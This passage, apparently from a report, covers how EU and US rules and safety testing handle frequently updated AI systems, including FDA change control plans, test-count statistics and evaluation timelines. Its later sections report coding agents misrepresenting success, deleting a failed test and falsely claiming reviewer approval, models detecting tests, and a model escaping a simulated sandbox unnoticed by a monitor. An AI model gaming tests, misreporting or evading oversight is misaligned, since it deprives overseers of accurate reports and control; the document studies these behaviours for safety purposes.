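Under Article 60, companies can test high-risk systems with real people if they have a testing plan, register the test, accept oversight by the authorities and get participants' informed consent, among other safeguards. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a preview of such a model falls outside the exemption, the developer may have to meet all the obligations that apply to a released model.

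An A/B test could count as either research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. If the product is high-risk, deployment might count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A company would then have to finish assessing a version before it could test with users whether it was worth releasing. But if every limited trial counted as research, a company could keep a product in "preview" and delay its obligations indefinitely. Of the three practices, an A/B test inside a commercial product seems the hardest to describe as happening before release, because the participants are ordinary customers using the service as usual.

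A company may also decide that a system used in a sensitive area such as recruitment is not high-risk, for example because the system only does preparatory work. The conditions in Article 60 then do not apply to tests of the system, unless an authority later rejects the classification.

Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr recommends against treating routine updates as substantial modifications, a position that would suit such companies, but also warns that reading the research exemption too generously could undermine the Act. Schnurr asks regulators for guidance on all three practices. Without that guidance, two companies could run the same preview and reach opposite conclusions about whether the Act applies.

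## When an update makes earlier evidence invalid

An approval normally applies to the version the assessor examined. Retraining replaces that version, so the X-ray team's approval could be out of date within a month. A regulator could insist on approving every new version, but that would end short release cycles. If it instead let companies judge their own changes, the original approval would mean little after a year or two.

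As a compromise, the United States and the European Union both let a company describe future changes before the first approval and later make them without seeking approval again. The US scheme is for medical devices and is much more detailed. The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems in general, including recruitment tools.

### The predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 162 days for 168 devices from 2024. A team working in two-week sprints would complete eleven sprints in that time.

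A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA issued the current version in August 2025 with the same title and the same three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the current version includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

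The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether people or software will make each change, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original should catch the gradual decline that the outline by Lee and colleagues could miss.

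The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how one change affects another and the combined effect of making them all.

The X-ray team's plan might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | (1) Retrain the model on new X-rays up to four times a year. (2) Accept images from two more makes of mobile scanner. |
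| Modification protocol | Test each new model on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. It may rank at most one of 500 bedside images and four of 1,000 images of standing patients too low, all showing collapsed lungs. Notify hospitals a week before the update. |
| Impact assessment | More bedside images in training may make the model worse on standing patients, so the team tests both groups after either change. |

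### What a plan may not cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, its approved indications, which describe the condition and the patients it is for. Within those limits, FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

- better performance from retraining on new data
- new inputs, such as another make of scanner or the patient's age
- use in a specific group of patients within the population FDA originally approved.

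The "probably normal" label would almost certainly fall outside the plan because it would change the software's intended use. According to the 2026 review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a PCCP is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these updates and discuss them with the agency first.

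If a modified device fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and abandon that change. It may test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. An automated pipeline fits badly with these rules if it keeps retraining until some model passes. The X-ray team's second attempt at retraining was a mild case of this. Under a PCCP, a manufacturer would be wise to describe such second attempts in the protocol and reserve fresh test images for them.

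If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or seek a court order. Amending the plan usually requires a new submission.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is one of the few devices with a published account of an update under a PCCP. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Diagnosis is difficult enough that some patients need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. FDA authorised the first version in 2024.

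Version 1 used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Version 2 combines the two models. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

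The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, so differences between groups of patients could not distort the comparison. None of the patients had contributed to the training data. A panel of specialists had already determined each patient's diagnosis, with surgical tissue available for about 95% of them. Eighty-three patients had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
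| Patients with the disease whom it flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it did not flag (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Total flagged | 63 | 63 |

The first row gives the software's sensitivity and the second its specificity. The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case ten percentage points.

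Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The lower end of that interval is well above −10, so version 2 passed. It also passed on specificity, which rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7.

This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but weak evidence that it is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals in the table imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a statistical test with a p-value of 1.00, but it appears to compare how many patients each version flagged. Both flagged 63, so the result is not evidence of which version was more accurate.

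The ten-point margin was generous. Version 1 found 41% of the patients with the disease, so a loss of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it finds. Version 2 did not come close to a loss that large, but a considerably worse update might have been acceptable under the same plan.

Results from the same 300 patients had supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing them is much cheaper than running a new clinical study and allows a direct comparison between the two versions. But the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how version 2 handles newer scanners or current patients. If the company reuses the same group for versions 3, 4 and 5, the chance that a version passes by luck will grow. The developers acknowledge that they did not do a new independent validation.

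Version 2 also did not improve the software's weakest result. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease.

### How many devices have a plan

Most manufacturers do not use PCCPs. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). For 2024 alone, Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

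The dates explain part of the difference. FDA granted the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023, so most devices from that year had little chance of having one. But the dates cannot explain all of it. If both teams had counted the same way, the other two years together would have had only 15 plans among 626 devices (2.4%), which is hard to believe when 2025 was the first full year after FDA's guidance.

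The counting methods therefore probably differ. Almarie and colleagues checked FDA's public summaries for a plan, whereas Dabek and colleagues counted authorised plans in FDA's databases. The lists of devices may differ too. Almarie and colleagues consulted FDA's list in May 2025, and their 168 devices for 2024 are well below the other study's average of about 265 a year. If their list was incomplete, their percentage could be too high or too low. In both studies, at least five in six devices had no plan.

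The public descriptions of the 43 plans were often incomplete:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Information missing from the public description may still be in the plan itself, because FDA reviews the full document and manufacturers may withhold trade secrets from the public. But a hospital may then be unable to find out what a supplier has permission to change.

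Nobody has established why uptake is so low. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that some barriers have yet to be identified, since manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans. Almarie and colleagues suspect uncertainty about how to put the plans into practice. FDA's procedure may also discourage some companies. If problems with a plan remain unresolved, FDA can authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, which gives a company eager to launch a reason to withdraw it.

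Uptake may grow as other countries adopt the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published principles for such plans, which apply only to changes in device software (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a high-risk system as a new one after a substantial modification, which is why it then needs another conformity assessment. Schnurr sets out the definition in Article 3(23), which has this structure:

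substantial modification = the initial assessment did not foresee or plan the change, **and** the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements **or** alters the assessed purpose.

A large change may therefore escape the definition if the company planned it, while a small unplanned one may not.

Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release, for example from users' feedback. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider, the company legally responsible for the system, settled it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The system must also stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A company that retrains a fixed model in-house every few months does not fit this wording very well. It would probably have to rely on Article 3(23)'s wording on foreseen or planned changes, although the result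 should be much the same.

A company that needs a new conformity assessment may be able to reuse some of its earlier evidence. The Act's concept of substantial modification comes from older product law, and the European Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law lets a company reuse tests and documents on anything the change did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new guard rail, but the experiments by Betley and colleagues showed how hard it is to know what retraining a model has left unaffected. The X-ray team could keep its evidence on how often radiologists check the bottom of the queue, but it would have to repeat its tests of the model.

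The EU approach resembles a PCCP, but the Act gives companies far less detail about what to put in the plan. Schnurr observes that companies can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leads to fewer reassessments later.

### Four changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them all. The retailer, not the vendor, would then become the provider of the new system and take on the provider's legal duties.

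The paper also describes four milder changes and leaves their status open. The right-hand column below suggests how a company might plan for each.

| Change | Why it might be substantial | Possible plan |
|---|---|---|
| HR ranks external applicants for every job, not just entry-level ones | The tool affects more people and has to judge different skills | List the types of job at the start and test the tool on each |
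| HR regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups | Fix the kind of data and set limits for every group |
| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist, although the code and training data are the same | Assess a range of settings and lock the rest |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool | Accuracy may change significantly | Specify the tests that any replacement must pass |

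Routine retraining is the easiest of these to plan, because the company knows what the new data will look like and can measure the results for each group.

The new cut-off shows why a definition based on code would not be enough. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. With a cut-off of 80 points, the tool shortlists 20 men and 16 women. When HR lowers the cut-off to 70, the tool shortlists 50 men and 25 women. Relative to the men's success rate, the women's has fallen from 80% to 50%, even though the model is unchanged. HR has used the product as intended if the vendor's assessment covered both cut-offs, but may have become a provider if the vendor tested only the original one.

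Of the four changes, replacing the model is the hardest to plan for, because the vendor cannot know how a model that doesn't exist yet will fail. The vendor can promise that any replacement will pass the old tests, but those tests target the old model's weaknesses. A replacement is therefore the strongest reason for a fresh assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the developer of the underlying model can also alter it without any action by the companies that use it. Those companies may have no contractual way to get the documents they need, so the paper recommends making the documents a condition of purchase.

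Small changes can also add up. Schnurr would exempt routine updates, partly because agile development is common practice in the industry, but suggests that companies could periodically check whether a series of minor updates had together become a substantial modification. Schnurr warns that these checks would add to the compliance burden. The extra work might be modest for a company that already compares each version with the original, as FDA recommends.

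The European Commission has promised guidelines to clarify what counts as a substantial modification, according to European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. On 19 May 2026 it published draft guidelines on a different question, how to decide whether a system is high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the Commission had issued them by early December 2026. Companies have some time, since the high-risk rules do not apply until late 2027 or 2028, but those designing systems now have to guess how detailed a plan must be.

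Schnurr proposes that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical software does. Draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could also serve as a model. It distinguishes substantial software updates from routine ones by whether they create new ways to attack a product, or make a known risk more likely or more serious.

### A chain of four hospital systems

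Both the US and EU approaches examine one system at a time. Schnurr's example of a large hospital shows how an update can satisfy the rules and still cause harm somewhere else. The hospital has linked four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- **System B** suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
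- **System C** monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. To reduce false alarms, it tolerates larger changes in patients whom A rates as low-risk.
- **System D** helps staff to allocate beds and discharge patients, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores that mean something different from the ones their vendors used in testing, so C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

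Suppose that, before the update, A gives an 80-year-old woman a 12% risk of serious complications. Anything above 10% counts as high, so C will raise an alarm if her heart rate passes 100. The new version of A puts her risk at 8%, which is closer to the truth, so C's alarm limit rises to 120. That night her heart rate reaches 110 and no alarm sounds, although one would have sounded under A's old, less accurate estimate. The vendor of C had tested the higher limit when nearly all low-risk patients were under 60, and a rate of 110 was less worrying in them.

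A's tests would not reveal this, because they compare A's predictions with what happened to patients. FDA's impact assessment covers the model and the other functions of the same device, but C is a separate product from another company. Schnurr finds that the EU's AI Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose (Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). They may help to establish that such a chain is high-risk, but would not establish who must reassess it when one vendor releases an update.

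The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because it knows how the systems connect. It could require notice of every update to A and run C on both the old and new scores for a few weeks before switching. This would be sensible, but A's vendor could then release updates only as fast as its customers could check them.

### How much freedom a plan leaves

A plan fixed in advance restricts what a team may change much more than how often. FDA's guidance allows for anything from annual updates to continuous ones. However, an agile team expects to learn at sprint reviews what its users need, while a plan covers only the changes that the team thought of before approval. For the X-ray team, the US rules would probably divide the backlog as follows:

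| Backlog item | Route to release |
|---|---|
| Fix a screen that loads slowly | Record the change; no submission |
| Retrain on new bedside images | Follow the plan |
| Accept a make of scanner listed in the plan | Follow the plan |
| Accept a very different scanner that the plan omits | New submission |
| Add the "probably normal" label | New submission |

The team can still build the last two items in ordinary sprints and show them to radiologists, but it can't release them until they are approved. The delay matters most to supporters of staged release, because they learn nothing about a feature's real use while it waits five months for approval.

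A team could ask for a broader plan. FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing may support a wider range of changes, but it still wants each change to be specific. The team would have to design tests for features it might never build, which is the kind of speculative work agile methods are meant to avoid.

But the restriction also improves safety by limiting the drift into unassessed uses that worried Kelts and Sharma. With a PCCP, somebody has to compare each significant change with the approved use, so a team could not add the "probably normal" label as an ordinary backlog item. The check helps less when doctors start using unchanged software in a new way, because no update triggers it.

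These plans therefore suit a product like Fibresolve, whose purpose is settled and whose developers mainly want to improve its accuracy or support more equipment. A start-up that is still working out what its product is for would probably need changes outside its plan within a few sprints.

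## Whether safety testing can keep pace with releases

A change plan specifies which tests an update must pass, but the team still has to finish them before the next release. Computers can run thousands of tests overnight, but people need much longer to collect suitable test cases, work out what the failures mean and think of new dangers to test for. How much testing a team needs depends mainly on how rare a failure it has to rule out.

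### How many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a team wants to show that its system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. It runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, each test would pass with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them would pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

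n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer is always close to three divided by *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Requiring a perfect score can reject even good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as safe as the team needs, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 uses, the chance is still only 74%. The team could allow one failure if it ran about 4,740 tests, which would raise the safer system's chance of passing to 92%. A team that releases once a year can easily fit in the extra tests, but one that releases every fortnight has to repeat them each time.

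The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from ten videos amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. To reflect real use, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure the probability that a model misclassifies an input drawn at random from the system's "operational profile". The profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

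For example, suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in 10,000 images by day and once in 50 at night, and a tenth of its images come from night driving. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about one in 480. A test set of 2,995 daytime images would probably produce no failures, and the team would conclude that the rate was below one in 1,000.

### Twenty attempts at the same test

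A 5% chance of wrongly passing a system sounds small, but an agile team takes the test repeatedly. Suppose it produces 20 builds, or complete versions, all with exactly the unacceptable failure rate, and tests each on new cases. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A team that releases whichever build passes first therefore has a 64% chance of releasing one that is not good enough. With one build per two-week sprint, 20 attempts would take 40 weeks, but an automated pipeline might make them in a few days.

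The team can solve this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing the 5% among them. With 20 builds, each has a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing and needs 5,989 tests, only twice as many as before. The team has to count every failed attempt, including any that a developer ran informally.

The danger comes mainly from builds that are only slightly too unsafe. If all 20 builds had twice the unacceptable rate, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one would pass the original test. A team isn't relying only on luck if each build really is better than the last, but the test results alone may not be enough to distinguish improvement from luck.

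### Reusing one test set across sprints

Those calculations assumed new test cases for every build. Collecting 2,995 cases each fortnight is expensive, so the team will be tempted to reuse the old ones, which causes a different problem.

Suppose a system fails in 30 rare situations, each of which occurs once in 10,000 uses. Its failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit of 0.1%. A random set of 2,995 cases will contain about eight of these situations. The team fixes all eight and runs the same set again. The new build gets a perfect score, which seems to show that it meets the limit. But 22 situations remain, and the true failure rate is 0.22%. On a new random set of the same size, the build would have only about one chance in 700 of another perfect score.

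Fixing the eight failures made the system safer, and the developers did nothing dishonest. But they used the cases to find faults, which Dong and colleagues call debug testing, and then used the same cases to estimate the system's reliability, which is assessment testing. Each purpose needs its own cases. Even developers who never look at individual failures will gradually fit the system to the test set if they keep whichever build scores best on it.

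The most direct remedy is to keep a reserve of cases that developers never see and use each one in only one assessment. Used cases can still go into the tests for whether past faults have returned. A reserve works well for a popular chatbot, which gets new cases every day, but badly when the dangerous cases are rare. A hospital, for example, might need years to collect another 2,995 examples of an uncommon disease.

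A team can also save effort by matching the tests to the change. Fixing a slow screen doesn't require repeating every test of the model, adding documents to a chatbot requires testing its answers, and retraining a model requires the full set of tests. Paul and Nandy's pipeline sorts changes in roughly this way. But somebody has to predict what a change could affect, and the experiments by Betley and colleagues showed how wrong such predictions can be for a trained model. Running a small random sample of the other tests would give some protection against surprises, although it would miss rare ones.

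Some evaluations will never fit into a sprint. Experts may need weeks to look for ways of misusing a model, and a study of how doctors come to rely on software may take months. Such evaluations can run on their own schedule, as Google DeepMind planned for its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic publishes a periodic risk assessment, most recently its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, separately from the system card that describes the tests of each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, refers to the risk report when it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low.

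A team that runs safety tests on a separate schedule from its releases also needs a rule for when to hold the next round of tests early. The GPT-4o update showed that this rule cannot depend on capability alone.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If one engineer's daily output took a colleague 20 minutes to review in 2024, reviewing it as carefully would now take over 15 hours. Engineers must therefore be reading less of the code, reading it faster or leaving some of the reading to AI.

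The volume of code is a crude measure of safety testers' workload. Some of the new code may be tests, and most changes to a company's code do not produce a new model to evaluate. But reviewers have to find the few changes that affect how a model learns, what the monitors look for or whether a test environment is connected to the internet. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, a mistake about internet access was enough to let models reach real systems.

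In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) explains how AI makes sprint planning harder for Scrum teams. AI can produce a 20-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours. The same backlog item might take two hours with AI and 16 without, so a team's past speed is no longer a good guide to how much it can finish in a sprint. Teams then take on too much, and unreviewed work piles up. Bara also argues that people check AI output less carefully because it looks polished, when they should check it more carefully. Bara proposes giving every AI output a named human owner and explicitly planning time to check it. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested it in the field.

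Coding agents can also interfere with the tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Agents also evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. Some sessions may fall into both groups.

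At that rate, a company that ran 100 sessions a day would have about two cases of misrepresented success a day. A deleted test cannot fail, so an automated release rule that counts only failures would approve the new version. The rule should also check that every required test ran, and the coding agent should not have permission to edit the safety tests.

### How long evaluations of frontier models take

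Published dates give a rough idea of the time available for testing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch (METR, 2026). Outside evaluators can therefore finish in time, but partly because they test an unfinished version. Someone then has to show that the finished version is similar enough for the results to apply.

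Evaluators can also save time by running fewer tests. When METR evaluated Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model did too well on them to establish a limit, and METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

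Hard tasks are slow and expensive to make. Evaluators measure a task's difficulty by paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks to complete these attempts.

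In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure progress by how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models have reached 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will pass 32 hours in less than a month, before the ten specialists are halfway through. A model at that level would still fail about half of the new tasks, so they would remain useful for a short time.

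Real work may be changing more slowly than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, but it is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour benchmark result as 27 hours of ordinary work. The gap doesn't help evaluators much, because they still run out of tests that the models fail.

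An accident can also take away testing time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after an incident it reported in August, and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, a first for the company according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The timing does not establish that the pause was the reason.

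### What AI tools speed up

AI helps most with reading transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did during an evaluation. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read the transcript, which is roughly ten million words long. The paper's software labels the phases of the work on a timeline and links each label to the relevant part of the transcript. In this case, it showed that the agents had spent much of their effort on routine operations and writing up, with little sign of sustained work on new hypotheses, which a final score would not have shown.

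In Anthropic's wider search after its cybersecurity incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). At a minute each, the review would have taken one person about 85 working years, so it would have been impractical without AI. But an earlier search by AI agents had missed an entire set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

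The AI reader can also misread transcripts. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) advises reviewers to check both the original passages and how the automated analysis reached its result. Pilditch and colleagues add that analysts can set up such tools in many ways, so two teams could reach different conclusions from the same transcript.

AI has been much less useful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters more than the time saved on reading, because running tests faster does not help a team that cannot think of the right test.

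Few studies have measured how much time automation saves. The clearest measurement still comes from Paul and Nandy's audit of a chatbot, but that audit checked the system against a fixed list of criteria, which is close to the ideal case for automation. Evaluators of a new frontier model will probably save a smaller share of their time.

### Models that suspect a test

Running more tests helps less if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI published new results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test (AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests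 and adapt their answers* (2026)). Software that only ranks X-rays cannot recognize a test, so the problem mainly concerns general-purpose models and products built on them.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the evidence is worthless. But suppose a model passes 2,995 tests without a failure and suspects a test in 96% of them. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the team can still use the earlier formula to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If its good behaviour under suspicion is no evidence of how it behaves in real use, only the other 120 or so tests count, and they show only that the rate is below about one in 40. The team would then need some 75,000 tests to get back to one in 1,000.

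While auditing Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. A safety case needs that estimate, and developers could produce it by running the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and comparing the results.

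Without such an estimate, even an apparent improvement is hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the AISI incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they detected the test (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

When a model believes it is in a simulation, a failed safety test remains more informative than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this, and it could also mistake real people for simulated ones. A safety team can therefore still treat failed tests as reasons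 to stop a release, but it should be more cautious about treating passed tests as reasons to go ahead.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of this difficulty, but AISI's results suggest that monitoring is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. For instance, without writing down any working, OpenAI's Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less evidence when the model needs to write less.

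In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in under 15% of their attempts. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring is still useful. But a team that relies on it to make up for weak pre-release tests needs to retest the monitor with every new model.

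## What must be written down, and when

An assessor can use a test result only if somebody recorded which model it came from, what data the team used and what counted as a pass. Agile teams and safety specialists have long disagreed about how much of this to write down. Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen (2018), in *A Conceptual Model of Agile Software Development in a Safety-Critical Context*, reviewed 51 papers and found that 35 discussed light documentation as a problem. They think the subject has had too much attention. Timing probably deserves more attention, because a developer can note the reason for a decision in a minute on the day it is made but may be unable to recover it a year later.

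### How much to settle before the first sprint

The V-model assumes that a team can find most hazards at the start. In Doss and Kelly's survey of 31 practitioners, cited by Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, half reported that this did not always work. (Some may have skipped the question, since half of 31 is not a whole number.) Of the respondents, 87% had worked on safety-critical systems and 77% had used agile methods. They strongly supported revisiting the hazard analysis, safety requirements and safety case throughout a project.

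An engineer who had seen one late hazard in a 20-year career could agree with "not always", so the survey doesn't show how much an early analysis misses. It also doesn't show that early analysis is a waste of time, and Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser still recommend one. They would decide its size by how much the requirements are likely to change, how critical the system is, how hard later changes would be, and how well the team knows the field. They also want a written design for each safety story before it enters a sprint, which is later than in a V-model but early enough for an outsider to object.

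Tordrup Heeager and Nielsen distinguish incremental development, which adds new parts to a system, from iterative development, which reworks existing parts. Much of the agile literature ignores this distinction. If the X-ray team adds a screen that shows how long each image has waited, that is an increment, and the team can write a new page of documentation and leave most of the old ones alone. If it replaces the ranked queue with three colour-coded groups, it has reworked the product, and somebody must find every passage, test and safety argument that mentions the ranking.

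They suggest that incremental development "seems better suited" to safety-critical software. They drew this proposition from a few papers without comparing any projects, and they leave it for other researchers to test. It is plausible for ordinary code but less useful for a trained model, because retraining counts as rework no matter how little data the team adds.

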